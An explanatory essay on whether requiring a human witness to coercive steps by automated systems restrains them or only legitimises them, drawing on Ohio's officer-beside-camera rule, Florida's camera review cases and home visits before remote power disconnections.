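# Human Witnesses to Coercive Action by Automated Systems

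## What it means to have a person present who does not decide

A 2015 Ohio law allowed cities to run speed and red-light cameras only while a police officer was present at the camera. Court News Ohio's *Restrictions to Use of Red-Light Cameras Ruled Unconstitutional* reports that the state's Supreme Court struck down this rule in 2017, noting that the officer did not have to see the offence.

The fine in that case is a coercive step, meaning an act that imposes a burden on someone without their consent. Other examples are cutting off a household's electricity, a seizure, an arrest and the use of physical force. The officer is there because of a witness requirement, a rule that permits a coercive step only if a specified person is present. That person need not decide anything. Some legal systems have long required police to bring outside witnesses to a search. Automated systems can now take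 steps that once needed officials on the spot, and a required witness would put a human back at the scene. The witness might restrain the machine or only make its actions easier to accept, depending on what their presence changes.

### Four roles

People who work around an automated system do quite different jobs, and legal and technical writing often runs them together.

The decider is the person or system whose judgement determines whether the step goes ahead. Michigan's unemployment agency gave that role to its fraud-detection software, MIDAS. The system flagged suspects, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored, charged the suspects with fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take their tax refunds and wages. No human took part, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount in *Humans in the Loop* (2023).

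A reviewer must approve the system's output before it takes effect. In Dayton, which challenged Ohio's law, an officer looked at the camera's images to confirm a violation before issuing a notice to the vehicle's owner.

An operator runs or supervises the machine and can step in, but the machine does not need approval to act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard while the robots find and pick items by themselves.

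A witness only has to be present. In Ohio, for example, an officer had to be at the roadside, but the camera detected offences whether or not the officer was looking.

Baum and Laux distinguish the reviewer from the operator by what happens if the person does nothing. Without the reviewer's contribution no output appears, so they call the reviewer a gate and reserve the familiar phrase "human in the loop" for this position. The operator's machine produces its output anyway, which makes the operator a switch, or a "human on the loop". A well-known scale of automation levels treats this difference as a single step. At one level the computer acts if the person approves, so silence blocks the action. At the next it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time, so silence allows the action.

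A witness fits neither description well. The camera may not lawfully run without a witness present, but its operation does not depend on the witness's judgement, which need not be reported to anyone. The requirement for a witness is also only a legal one. Unless an engineer builds the officer's presence into the camera's controls, the camera will keep photographing after the officer drives away, so somebody has to enforce the requirement.

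### How one person slides between roles

A job title is a poor guide to someone's actual role. A reviewer becomes a witness by rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to an objection. Baum and Laux note that the action still depends causally on this person's click, but the click involves no judgement. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment" and describes one way that people come to rubber-stamp. In this research, systems that gave people direct answers were associated with heavier reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on the system were worse at spotting even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. Time pressure and productivity targets also encourage rubber-stamping, because questioning the machine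 burdens the official more than agreeing with it.

Speed can also leave an operator present but unable to decide. Baum and Laux use the example of an autonomous car whose driver has time to override the choice of route, but whose emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct. During the braking, the driver is only a witness.

A witness can also become a reviewer. If a step has no effect until the witness signs, and the witness may decline, then the signature is an approval. Even when no signature is needed, a witness whose presence is legally required can stop the step by leaving, but only until the agency finds a replacement.

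One person may also openly hold two roles, such as an official who keeps a process running and is also supposed to watch it for faults. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable but doubt that such a person keeps enough critical distance. They propose a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation, who looks at patterns across many cases.

After these changes, the person blamed is not always the person with power over the outcome. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge", coined by M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who bears legal and moral responsibility without any real influence on the outcome. A witness could easily become one, because the record will name them as present at the scene.

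### Genuine checks and legitimacy devices

A witness requirement is a genuine check if the system takes fewer wrongful coercive actions with a witness than without one, or if officials correct more of them. It is a legitimacy device if it makes people more likely to accept the action, or lowers the legal risk of taking it, whether or not it prevents wrongs.

The comparison with the unwitnessed system is necessary because a witness's record is hard to interpret. Baum and Laux point out that a witness who could intervene but does not has no causal effect on that output, although the same witness would have stopped a defective one. A record with no objections may therefore mean that the system worked properly or that the witness was not paying attention.

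Data from Michigan allow a rough version of the comparison, though for reviewers rather than witnesses. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent in the fraud findings that MIDAS made alone, and 44 per cent in those where a human reviewer took part. The reviewers seem to have made a large difference, but nearly half of the accusations they handled were still false. The figures do not come from a controlled trial, so the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest.

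It also matters whether one counts wrongful steps or their share of the total. Suppose a city's cameras issue 10,000 fines a month, of which 500 are wrong, and the wages of roadside officers force the city to switch off half its cameras. If the errors were spread evenly, wrongful fines would fall to 250 while the error rate stayed at 5 per cent. This is a check by the definition above, but an indiscriminate one, because it also removes 4,750 deserved fines and does not require any officer to notice anything.

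The realistic alternative to a system with a witness may be no system at all. Ohio defended its officer rule as a compromise that stopped short of banning the cameras. Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, argues that oversight requirements often legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing the faults. If a witness requirement persuades a legislature to accept a bad system it would otherwise have rejected, people can end up worse off even if the witness regularly prevents some wrongs.

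Preventing wrongs and winning acceptance can come apart completely. The table gives four invented versions of the roadside officer.

| | Acceptance rises or legal risk falls | Acceptance and legal risk stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful fines, or more put right | The officer sees that a branch hides the speed sign and has the camera switched off. Drivers hear of it and trust the remaining fines more. | Officers cost so much that the city removes half its cameras, and wrongful fines halve. Drivers resent the rest as much as before. |
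| As many wrongful fines as before | The officer sits in a parked car and looks at a phone. Drivers assume that the police have checked each fine. | The officer parks out of sight and checks nothing, and drivers never learn of the arrangement. The city pays the wages. |

The officer with the phone is the most worrying of these, because drivers who believe someone has checked their fines may be slower to contest incorrect ones.

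### How presence could restrain a system

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why policymakers might put a person into an automated process, and these reasons demand different things of that person. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision needs only insight into how the machine reached it. Other purposes, such as saving a job, absorbing liability or showing that something has been done about the risk, require little more than the person's presence. These purposes don't help the person who faces the fine or the arrest. Whether a passive witness serves dignity is more debatable. On a strong view, a human's presence is itself a mark of respect, while on a weaker view it matters only if that human can listen, explain or adjust the outcome. Friction, which means slowing the process down, is the purpose that best suits a passive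 witness, because people are slow and the system has to wait for them.

Taken more broadly, presence could restrain an automated system in five ways:

- It costs money, so an agency with a fixed budget can afford fewer coercive steps.
- It brings contact with the person affected, who can point out a mistake or a hardship that the system's data do not show.
- It deters, because the people who configure and dispatch the machine may take more care if someone will see the result.
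- It lets someone refuse or halt the step, provided that the witness has stop power, meaning the authority and the practical means to pause or end a step under way.
- It produces testimony, since a witness can later tell a court, a superior or a journalist what happened.

The cost of having a witness restrains the agency even if the witness is asleep, but testimony is worthless unless the witness was paying attention. The law professor Matthew Tokson observes in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that shame will not keep an automated system from using deadly force on command, so a witness can deter only the humans behind it.

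Tokson's broader subject is what disappears when machines replace police officers and soldiers: the expense of a large force, the hesitation before firing on peaceful protesters, and the employee who documents and reports abuses. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises a similar worry that nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or delay carrying them out. A witness would restore some of this, because the witness has to be paid and can tell others what happened. Refusal is harder to restore. A soldier's refusal had force when the order could not be carried out without soldiers, but a machine can act without the witness. The witness's refusal therefore has force only if the law gives it force or there is a working stop button.

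### Automated coercion in 2026 and the rules around it

Fines are the everyday form of coercion by automated systems. AI cameras have issued seatbelt fines for empty seats, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026). In Virginia, AI cameras have ticketed drivers for not fully stopping at stop signs where the drivers say they did stop, as Hawkins reports in *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* (2026). According to Tokson, physical coercion by machines is further along in China than in the United States. Some Chinese police robots scan faces in public places and follow a wanted person until officers arrive, and others knock suspects over or fire a net at them. Tokson describes American police robots as mainly carrying cameras and other sensors. In war, Forethought notes, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly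 assisted with targeting during the US military engagement with Iran. That helps someone else decide and is not yet a coercive step of its own.

As of December 2026, no known law or proposal explicitly requires a human witness to coercive action by AI. The closest is Ohio's camera rule, which is no longer in force. Lawmakers have used other measures instead.

For weapons, lawmakers have tried to ensure that a person decides. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would have a designated commander "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. For civilian decisions, lawmakers usually rely on human review or override. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts American human-in-the-loop bills into four groups. Some require human review, some let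 workers override the machine, some make a person gather independent evidence, and some reserve certain tasks for people. None of these groups requires only that a person be present, although the loosest wording may have much the same effect in practice. Virginia's 2025 law requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, and under certain other bills any human review, however cursory, frees a business from disclosing that it used AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that someone be able to override a high-risk system, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that this person need not be present.

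Proposals about robots tend to favour prohibition. A Massachusetts bill, which the state's House had passed by 155 votes to 1 by June 2026, would ban armed robots and the use of robots to restrain people, with exceptions for defence and some police work, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes rules that would bar border robots from detaining or arresting anyone. The Policing Project, a group that drafts rules for police technology, would have a human oversee a robot's interactions and answer for them, according to the magazine Governing, but that is an operator's role rather than a witness's. Although Forethought is concerned about losing officials who can refuse, it proposes activity logs, audits,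 authorisation by several people and better protection for whistleblowers.

Nobody can yet study a witness requirement written for AI, so the evidence has to come from older rules that require a person beside a camera, at a customer's door or in the room during a search.

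## Police officers posted beside traffic cameras

Ohio's traffic camera rule is the clearest case of a human witness requirement whose main effect was to raise costs. Ohio Revised Code's *Traffic law photo-monitoring devices* (2015), section 4511.093(B)(1), let a local authority use a speed or red-light camera "only if a law enforcement officer is present at the location of the device", and required the officer to stay there "at all times during the operation of the device". A city could not save money by hiring part-timers for the job, because the code defined the officer as a permanent, full-time employee of the police agency.

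The rule gave the officer beside the camera no task. It "doesn't say they have to be looking at anything," Akron's assistant law director said in Ideastream's *Camera Police*. An officer who personally saw an offence could write an ordinary ticket on the spot. If the officer saw the car and let it go, the city could still mail the owner a fine. A separate section of the Ohio Revised Code, *Examination of evidence* (2015), required an officer to examine the images and find a violation first, but this could be a colleague at a desk.

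So the officer at the roadside had no power to show leniency, although leniency was one of the arguments for the law. Its main sponsor, Senator Bill Seitz, complained in the Springfield News-Sun's *Traffic camera days numbered in Ohio* that nearly half of red-light citations went to drivers who turned right without fully stopping. He said most officers would not have ticketed them at 4 a.m. on an empty road. Desk officers could already use such judgement. A 2015 PBS NewsHour report by Rick Karr shows a Columbus police lieutenant playing back a turn on red, deciding that the driver had looked and nobody was nearby, and rejecting the citation.

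Ohio legislators seem to have required officers beside traffic cameras in order to make the cameras more expensive to run. According to the Associated Press report *Ohio traffic-camera law takes enforcement to busy freeways* (2015), they could not ban the cameras outright because the state's Supreme Court had twice upheld cities' right to use them. Claims Journal's *Officer Requirement for Red Light Camera Clears Ohio Senate* (2014) reports that one Republican senator called the requirement "an effective ban" and voted against it. Seitz countered that if cameras really improved safety, cities would keep using them with officers present. On this view, the expense tests a city's motives, since a city that only wants revenue will give up the cameras once the revenue stops covering the officers' wages.

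### What an officer adds to the price of a ticket

The result of the test depends heavily on how many citations a camera issues. Suppose an hour of an officer's time costs $70. If the camera issues *n* citations an hour, the officer adds 70/*n* dollars to the cost of each. That is $2 at 35 citations an hour. At one citation every two hours it is $140, which is more than the $95 fine that Columbus charged.

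A city interested only in money would keep a camera as long as its share of the fines exceeded $70 an hour. Columbus's contractor took about 30 per cent of each fine, leaving the city roughly $66, so a camera there would have needed slightly more than one paid citation an hour. One speed camera on Salem Avenue in Dayton produced 17,137 tickets in 2013 and 2014, according to Dayton Daily News' *Cities fear rise in accidents as traffic camera use ends*. That average of just under one ticket an hour, day and night, would have made the camera a borderline case.

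Springfield's city manager said that matching the city's cameras would take at least 42 officers. The cameras had issued about 89,285 citations since 2006, so with officers working normal hours, each citation would take roughly eight officer-hours, or $560 at an illustrative wage of $70 an hour. Columbus officials estimated that compliance would cost more than $12 million a year.

A city could spend less on officers by running the camera only at busy times, since an officer had to be present only while it ran. That would end the 4 a.m. tickets that bothered Seitz, but only because the road was too quiet at that hour to justify paying an officer.

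Many places in Ohio stopped using traffic cameras, and Government Technology later reported that use dropped off particularly after the 2015 law. The radio station WCBE reported that Dayton said it would turn off its fixed cameras and send officers with mobile units to high-incident intersections. The rule could therefore push enforcement towards dangerous places as well as away from them. Newburgh Heights, a village near Cleveland, hired six more officers whose only duty was to park near the cameras.

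Newburgh Heights also found a cheaper way to comply. Its officers took hand-held cameras to an overpass above Interstate 77, where as many as 90,000 cars pass on a working day. The village had mailed only about 200 tickets when the Associated Press visited, but its mayor said that it could write 1,000 a day. That would be about 42 an hour even if spread over 24 hours, and the officer would add less than $2 to the cost of each ticket. Youngstown did the same on its freeways and had cited 3,600 people by the start of November 2015. Stationary cameras had covered only local roads, so the law brought camera enforcement to drivers who had not faced it before, and Seitz said that he had "no idea how to combat the problem."

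An officer with a hand-held camera has to aim it at a car, so the officer is an operator as well as a witness. The expense of posting officers did not distinguish cities that cared about safety from those that wanted money. Either kind could afford an officer above a busy freeway, and a city that wanted a camera for safety at a quiet but dangerous junction might not be able to pay for an officer there.

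### The cities' safety case

The cities said the rule would get people hurt, and they had figures to support this. Dayton reported that crashes at intersections with cameras had fallen by nearly 50 per cent, and Springfield reported a similar fall between 2007 and 2012. In Columbus, right-angle crashes at camera sites fell by 74 per cent between 2005 and 2008.

These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and they probably overstate the effect. Dayton chose its first sites because they had many accidents, and accident numbers at a place picked after a bad run tend to fall somewhat anyway. Karr also notes that studies of red-light cameras disagree about their effect on total crashes, because drivers who brake hard to avoid a ticket may be hit from behind. Most of the evidence shows fewer right-angle crashes, which tend to be severe. Government Technology's *Ohio Bills Would Let Local Voters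 Approve Traffic Cameras* reports that a camera vendor's representative cited federal data to Ohio senators in 2026 showing that fixed speed cameras reduced crashes by up to 54 per cent on some urban roads. A vendor will naturally quote the high end of the range, but it would be surprising if switching off so many cameras had not made the roads less safe.

The officer rule also makes effective cameras especially hard to afford, because the officer's cost is spread over fewer citations. Columbus said that its citations had fallen by more than 70 per cent as drivers learned to stop, which would more than triple the officer's cost per citation. School zones are hard to staff because there are many of them and each needs its own officer. At the 2026 hearings, a state representative from Parma pointed out that his city has more than 50 schools and about 115 police officers.

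Senator Thomas Patton argues in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Local lawmaker proposes plan to shut down many speed cameras* that a ticket arriving 30 days later does nothing for the people who were nearby, whereas a parked police car makes everybody slow down. That may well be true, but the officer is restraining drivers rather than restraining the camera, and would slow them just as much if there were no camera.

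### Why the rule fell

Dayton's challenge succeeded under the home-rule clause of Ohio's constitution, which lets cities make their own police regulations unless these conflict with the state's "general laws". In *Dayton v. State* (2017), the Ohio Supreme Court had to decide whether the officer rule was a general law, an issue that had little to do with whether the officer was useful.

The state defended its compromise by arguing that cameras would become secondary tools, which spared officers from having to stop every violator. Justice Fischer rejected this argument in a lead opinion that two other judges joined. A law that limits cities' powers must serve an overriding statewide interest, and Fischer found none, because posting an officer defeats a camera's purpose of saving police time. He added that the camera was still doing the enforcing, and so was not secondary, because the officer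 did not have to witness the violation.

Two more justices agreed that the rule was invalid but gave a different reason. Justice French wrote that a general law must set a rule of conduct for citizens, but this one only told cities how to enforce existing rules.

Justice DeWine, in dissent, thought the lead opinion should have addressed the purpose of the legislation rather than that of a traffic camera. Legislators had been trying to settle a long argument over whether the cameras were a source of revenue or a safety measure, and he thought it was not the court's role to judge the result. Justice O'Neill joined him, though he called it absurd for the legislature to hold that cameras "need a police officer to watch them doing their work".

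No line of reasoning in the Dayton case won four votes, as DeWine pointed out a few months later in the Ohio Supreme Court's *Springfield v. State* (2017). Three of the seven judges therefore backed the remark about not witnessing the violation, and they made it to show that the cameras were not secondary. None of the opinions considered whether an officer's presence made the fines more accurate. The judgment also would not prevent a state without a similar home-rule clause from passing the same law.

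### Cost without the officer

On the day of the ruling, Seitz called it a "pyrrhic victory" for the cities and promised to "take the profit out of policing for profit" (Associated Press, 2017). The legislature did so in 2019. Under the new law, as described in the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Dayton v. State* (2022), the state would reduce a city's share of a state fund by the amount the city collected in camera fines, and the city would have to pay nonrefundable court costs in advance when it filed a ticket in court. The legislature also re-enacted the officer rule that the 2017 ruling had struck down.

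The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously upheld the funding cut and the deposit in 2022. According to Court News Ohio's *State Funding Cuts for Cities Collecting Traffic Camera Fines Constitutional*, the court reasoned that these measures might discourage cameras but did not forbid them.

If the concern was revenue, the funding cut addresses it more directly than posting officers beside cameras. It removes the gain from fines on busy freeways and quiet streets alike, and it doesn't tie up a police officer. For fines in school zones, the state returns the withheld money to the city for school safety. Cities still dislike the cut. *Opponent Testimony for House Bill 843* (McCarthy, 2026), submitted on behalf of Ohio's mayors, argues that the fund supports essential services and that the state should not use it to penalise cities.

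The officer rule is still in the Ohio Revised Code (*Traffic law photo-monitoring devices*), but it no longer applies to anyone. The 2017 judgment freed cities and villages from it, and counties and townships have been banned from using the cameras since June 2025. A bill introduced in May 2026 would repeal the rule and require cities to win a local vote before using cameras (Marcy, 2026, *H.B. 843 Bill Analysis*). According to the bill's sponsors, Ohio communities have held 14 such votes and approved cameras in one.

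### Officers who attend and officers who decide

Other states also put an officer near the camera, but they differ in what they expect of that person.

| Rule | Where the officer is | Who decides on the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2015 | Beside the camera while it runs | Whichever officer examines the images, unless the one present writes a ticket |
| Utah | With the photo radar unit | The photo radar section does not specify |
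| Kentucky, work zones | In a marked vehicle, in or near the end of the zone | The officer, using the transmitted images |
| Arkansas, since 2023 | Close enough to cite the driver at the time | The officer who issues the citation |
| Florida, red lights | At a screen | The officer, after a contractor has sorted the images |

Utah's rule is the closest to Ohio's. Utah Code's *Photo radar* (2005) allows the device only in school zones or where the limit is 30 miles per hour or less, and only "when a peace officer is present with the photo radar unit". Legislators have twice tried to relax this requirement. The Utah Legislature's *Traffic Enforcement Amendments* (2022) would have removed it in school zones and active construction zones but kept it on other slow roads. The Utah Legislature's *Automated Safety Enforcement in School and Construction Zones* (2024) proposed a pilot programme without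 an officer in some circumstances. Its sponsor told St. George News that police groups were interested because they were short-staffed in those zones. Neither bill became law, and the 2026 text of the code still requires the officer.

Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Automated speed enforcement devices in highway work zone* (2025) allows an officer to cite a driver at the time of the offence, based on the camera's images. The driver must be going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, and at least one worker must be present in the work zone.

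Arkansas law used to require an officer to be present with the camera and to issue the citation at the time and place of the violation. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 707* (2023) removed the requirement to be with the camera and the words "and place", but officers must still cite the driver at the time of the violation. The state's highway police now use work-zone cameras to detect phones in drivers' hands, but they do not send tickets by post. According to AASHTO Journal's *Arkansas Work Zone Cameras See Handheld Device Use*, the camera alerts an officer further down the road, who can pull the driver over at the end of the zone.

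If a stop takes 15 minutes, one officer can issue at most four citations an hour, however busy the road is, and each costs at least $17.50 at the illustrative wage. Ohio's rule did not limit citations this way, which is why the freeways were so attractive. In a stop, the officer also meets the actual driver, whereas Ohio presumes that the registered owner was driving until the owner shows otherwise. The driver also gets a chance to explain, as a household does when a utility has to visit before cutting off the power.

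### The officer at a screen

Florida's courts have argued about how much of the decision an officer has to make. In Hollywood, Florida, a contractor reviewed the images first and sent an officer only those it judged to show a violation. The officer clicked "Accept", and the contractor printed and mailed the notice, according to Midpage's summary of *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014). An appeal court held that the city had improperly handed police power to a private company, and the driver escaped the citation.

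Four years later, in *Jimenez v. State*, the Florida Supreme Court was less strict. It held that a contractor may sort the images under the city's written guidelines if a trained officer then determines whether there is probable cause for a citation. The main opinion, as FlaglerLive quotes it, allows the contractor to review images "for any purpose short of making the probable cause determination". The court disapproved the earlier ruling to the extent that it conflicted with this one.

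For a driver worried about a wrongful fine, the officer's decision to accept or reject an image matters more than the contractor's sorting. An image the contractor discards leads to no fine, but when the contractor wrongly passes one on, the officer is the last person who can stop the citation before it goes out. An officer who clicks "Accept" without looking is rubber-stamping. How often reviewers catch such mistakes is a separate question, but the officer can at least see the evidence and reject it. The review is also cheap, adding about $1.17 to a citation from any camera at a minute per image, so it gives a city no reason to abandon its quiet sites.

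### Wrong citations

An officer in a parked car is badly placed to notice most camera errors. Ohio's presence rule did not require the officer to test the radar, read the number plate or identify the driver. Other parts of the same law dealt with those problems. Manufacturers had to attest to their devices' accuracy every year, an officer had to examine the images, and owners could swear that they had not been driving or ask for a hearing. None of these provisions needs a person at the roadside, and Dayton did not contest any of them in its appeal to the state's Supreme Court.

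Posting officers could therefore reduce wrongful fines mainly by limiting the number of cameras, but the reduction can be small, and wrongful fines can even rise. A city might have one freeway camera that issues 35 citations an hour and ten street cameras that each issue one every two hours. If 5 per cent of these 40 hourly citations are wrong, two drivers an hour receive a fine they don't deserve. Requiring an officer at every camera makes the street cameras unaffordable, so the city switches off all ten, and wrongful fines fall only from 2 to 1.75 an hour. If the city then makes up the lost income with a second freeway camera, also with an officer and as busy as the first, wrongful fines rise to 3.5 an hour.

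## Home visits before power is cut off remotely

Until recently, an electricity company had to send a worker to the property to cut off a customer for not paying. The worker took out a fuse or switched off the meter by hand, and might meet the household. A smart meter contains a switch that the company can open remotely, so nobody needs to visit.

The same connection lets a company switch a customer between paying after using electricity (a credit account) and paying in advance (prepayment). On prepayment, the supply stops when the credit runs out, which the industry calls self-disconnection. British suppliers used to need a court warrant to enter a home and fit a prepayment meter against the customer's wishes. They can now change a smart meter's setting without entering, according to *Extending protections on prepayment meters installed under warrant* (2025) by Ofgem, the energy regulator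 for Great Britain. By the end of 2025, 71 per cent of meters in Great Britain were smart or similar "advanced" models, according to the UK government's *Q4 2025 Smart Meters Statistics Report* (2026).

The worker who removed the fuse was an operator, and the household got a visit only because the old technology required one. If someone still visits a home with a smart meter, it is because a rule or company policy requires it. The power can be cut off whether or not they come, so their role is much closer to that of a witness.

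### What can happen at the door

A visitor can make sure that the household knows its power is about to be cut off. Kowalski reports in *Ohio advocates say there's still a need to knock on doors* that researchers who interviewed people across the United States found that many had missed the other warnings. The visitor can also learn things that the company doesn't know. In one Ohio case that Kowalski describes, a tenant kept the power on because the worker discovered that the home was rented and that the tenant had never received the shut-off notice. A visitor can also see a baby or a ventilator without being told about it, and may then be able to postpone the disconnection.

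A visit can therefore prevent a disconnection by giving the household more time to find money or help, by letting the household and visitor exchange information, or by letting the visitor decide to hold off. A compulsory waiting period would also give the household time, and a phone call can also convey information, but a person must visit to exercise discretion at the door.

Not every disconnection that a visit prevents would have been wrongful. If a household forgot a bill and pays when reminded, the visit has saved everyone trouble, but the company had made no mistake. Cutting off a tenant who had no notice or a patient who depends on a machine is more clearly wrong. Most available figures count all avoided disconnections together, so at best they give an upper limit on the wrongs that contact prevents.

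### Ohio's notice on the day of disconnection

Ohio has required a personal warning for decades. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Disconnection procedures for electric, gas, and natural gas utilities* requires a company to give at least 14 days' notice before disconnecting a customer and "personal notice" on the day. If the customer is out, the worker must tell another adult in the home. If no adult is there, the worker must attach a written notice somewhere conspicuous before cutting the supply. From November to mid-April, the company must also make contact ten days ahead.

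The company must authorise the worker to take payment on the spot, send for a colleague who can take it, or offer some other way to avoid disconnection. It can choose whether to let the worker agree a longer payment plan. The worker's power to stop a disconnection is narrow, because it usually depends on whether the household can pay, and the worker does not have to judge whether the disconnection is fair.

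A doctor or nurse can block disconnection for 30 days by certifying that it would endanger someone in the household who is ill. A household can use up to three of these medical certificates in a year. The clinician can certify the danger by telephone and send the paperwork within a week, so a household that first hears of the option from a visitor may still have time to use it.

In March 2015 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio let AEP Ohio drop the home visit before disconnection for 132,000 customers with smart meters, according to WOSU's *Court Rules AEP Can Shut Off Delinquent Accounts Remotely* (2015). The company had proposed an automated telephone call instead. It argued that home visits had not worked, citing a sample of 10,102 customers who were behind on their bills. Only 5.8 per cent of them, about 586 people, had asked for an extra hour to pay after a visit, and some of those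 still could not pay, as Kowalski reports in *Flip of a switch could cut power for Ohio utility's customers*. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, replied that the others who asked for the extra hour did pay and kept their power.

This figure is a poor measure of what visits achieve, because it includes people who asked for the hour but did not pay, and it apparently leaves out anyone who paid the worker straight away.

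AEP also argued that remote switching would save customers the charge for a worker's trip and let the company reconnect them without another one. Staff would no longer face dogs, threats or road accidents on these visits. Dave Rinebolt, who ran a group representing low-income customers, answered that visits protect customers' lives too. He cited a 93-year-old man in Michigan who froze to death after his electricity company restricted his supply and then shut it off remotely. AEP said it would not remotely disconnect anyone listed as vulnerable in its records. Rinebolt replied that the company would know about such people only if they had called to say so.

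The regulator later extended AEP's waiver to more of its territory and gave one to Duke Energy Ohio. A third company, AES Ohio, which has about 520,000 customers according to PUCO, applied in 2021. In August 2026 AES Ohio told customers that it had received approval and that its "personnel will no longer provide an in-person notice" at homes with smart meters. It will instead warn these customers by email, by telephone and on their bills. The personal notice rule is still in the code, but *Energy Disconnection and Reconnection*, from the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, now advises people with smart meters that a call or text may replace the visit.

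AEP's customers get a warning on the bill, a second warning ten days before disconnection, and an automated call or written message 48 hours before, according to Bluffton Icon's *AEP Ohio mailer includes disconnect procedure announcement*. Nobody leaves a notice at the property. Evidence in AEP's case suggested that the calls often fail to reach anyone. A live person answered barely a quarter of the automated calls, and roughly one in seven reached neither a person nor an answering machine.

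Visitors also often find nobody at home. A notice left on the door stays there, but it can go unread. In a gas supply dispute that did not involve unpaid bills, a company hung two notices on the front door of an unoccupied property, and the customer found them only after the pipes had frozen and burst. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the regulator's finding that this was adequate notice, according to Justia's *Harris Design Services v. Columbia Gas of Ohio, Inc*.

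### Disconnections after the waivers

In 2016, AEP's pilot area had 11 per cent of the company's residential customers but nearly 30 per cent of its disconnections. The number of disconnections per household was more than three times as high there as in the rest of AEP's territory.

The pilot area may simply have been poorer. If so, it would also have had more disconnections than other places before August 2015, and only figures from that period could show whether it did. Consumer groups later asked the regulator to collect shut-off data by zip code, which would have helped separate the effect of poverty from that of the meters. The regulator dismissed their calls for an investigation, according to Energy News Network's *Ohio regulators dismiss pleas to investigate utility power shutoffs* (2022).

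The change in AEP's share of disconnections over time is harder to explain by poverty. Before remote shut-offs, AEP made about a third of the disconnections reported by Ohio's investor-owned electricity companies. Between September 2020 and May 2021 it made nearly two-thirds, although it served less than a third of the customers. If its share of customers had stayed about the same, its disconnection rate rose from roughly the same as the other companies' rate to about four times as high.

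That second period followed a pandemic moratorium, during which unpaid bills piled up. Every company had this backlog, so it explains the high total of disconnections better than it explains AEP's growing share of them. AEP may have worked through its backlog faster than the others, but remote switches would have helped it do so. The regulator wrote in 2021 that it was "not surprising" for disconnections to rise with the efficiencies of smart meters. AEP maintained that people lose power because they don't pay, not because of the meters.

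Ohio's six regulated electricity companies cut off 344,589 households for non-payment between June 2025 and May 2026, an average of 7.7 per cent of their customers and more than in previous years, according to WYSU's *More Ohio households lost power because of nonpayment in the last year*. Maureen Willis, the Consumers' Counsel, blamed the cost of living but thought that remote switching could be adding to the problem. A typical household's bill from AES Ohio, for example, rose by about 9 per cent after a regulator's order in November 2025, according to the company's *Distribution Rate Review 2024*. The statewide total also mixes homes that were still due a visit with homes that were not, so it cannot show how much the visits mattered.

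Even if remote switching did cause much of the rise, the loss of contact with customers may not be the main reason. If about six in every 100 visits prevented a disconnection, in line with AEP's figure of 5.8 per cent, ending the visits would raise disconnections from 94 to 100, or about 6 per cent. Even if half of all visits had prevented one, ending them would only double the number. Both increases are smaller than the threefold difference in the pilot area.

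The rest could be due to poverty, or to visits being expensive, which limits how many crews can make, much as officers' wages limited the use of Ohio's traffic cameras. AEP issued about 2.1 million final disconnection notices in the year to May 2014, more than 8,000 per working day. Most of those customers presumably paid, but crews could have followed up only a fraction of the notices in person. Remote switches have no such limit. The Ohio figures therefore suggest that the visit requirement held down disconnections, but they don't show that conversations at the door were the reason.

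### Knock to Stay Connected

Companies in the Australian state of New South Wales have tried adding a visit some days before the disconnection, which isolates the effect of contact rather better. Retailers there bill the customers, while distributors run the wires and have traditionally carried out the disconnections that retailers order. Essential Energy, a distributor, began a formal trial of the extra visits in 2019, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *In-person visits before disconnection* (2025).

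The visitor, usually a meter reader, hands over the official warning and a leaflet about where to get help, then follows a short script urging the household to call its retailer. If nobody answers, the visitor leaves the papers by the door or in the mailbox. The visitor cannot agree to a payment plan, and the disconnection goes ahead unless the retailer cancels the order.

The distributors' motive was largely practical. One told the Justice and Equity Centre, a law and policy organisation, that 99 per cent of the time, when its crews cut off a home in the morning, they returned to reconnect it that afternoon. An early visit could save both trips. In 2023 the visits became part of a voluntary industry scheme called Knock to Stay Connected.

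| Company | Result | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Essential Energy, 2019 trial | 80% | Disconnections that did not go ahead |
| Essential Energy, routine visits since | 50–60% | Disconnections that did not go ahead |
| Endeavour Energy, pilot | 45–47% | Disconnections that did not go ahead |
| Jemena Gas Networks, very small pilot | 50% | Disconnections that did not go ahead |
| EnergyAustralia, a retailer | 69% | Households that got in touch |

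None of these results includes a comparison with similar households that had no visit, and some people pay at the last moment even without one. If 55 of 100 planned disconnections do not go ahead after a visit, but 25 would have been cancelled anyway, the visits prevented 30. It is also unclear why Essential Energy's rate fell after the trial. Staff may have made more effort when the scheme was new, or the trial may have included households that were easier to help.

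Avoiding disconnection is not always good for the household. The distributors' figures include customers who switched to another retailer, and the old retailer may then sell their debt to a collector. Others keep the power on by accepting a repayment plan they cannot afford. The companies do not track what happens to people afterwards, so there is no good evidence that a visit prevents the next threat of disconnection.

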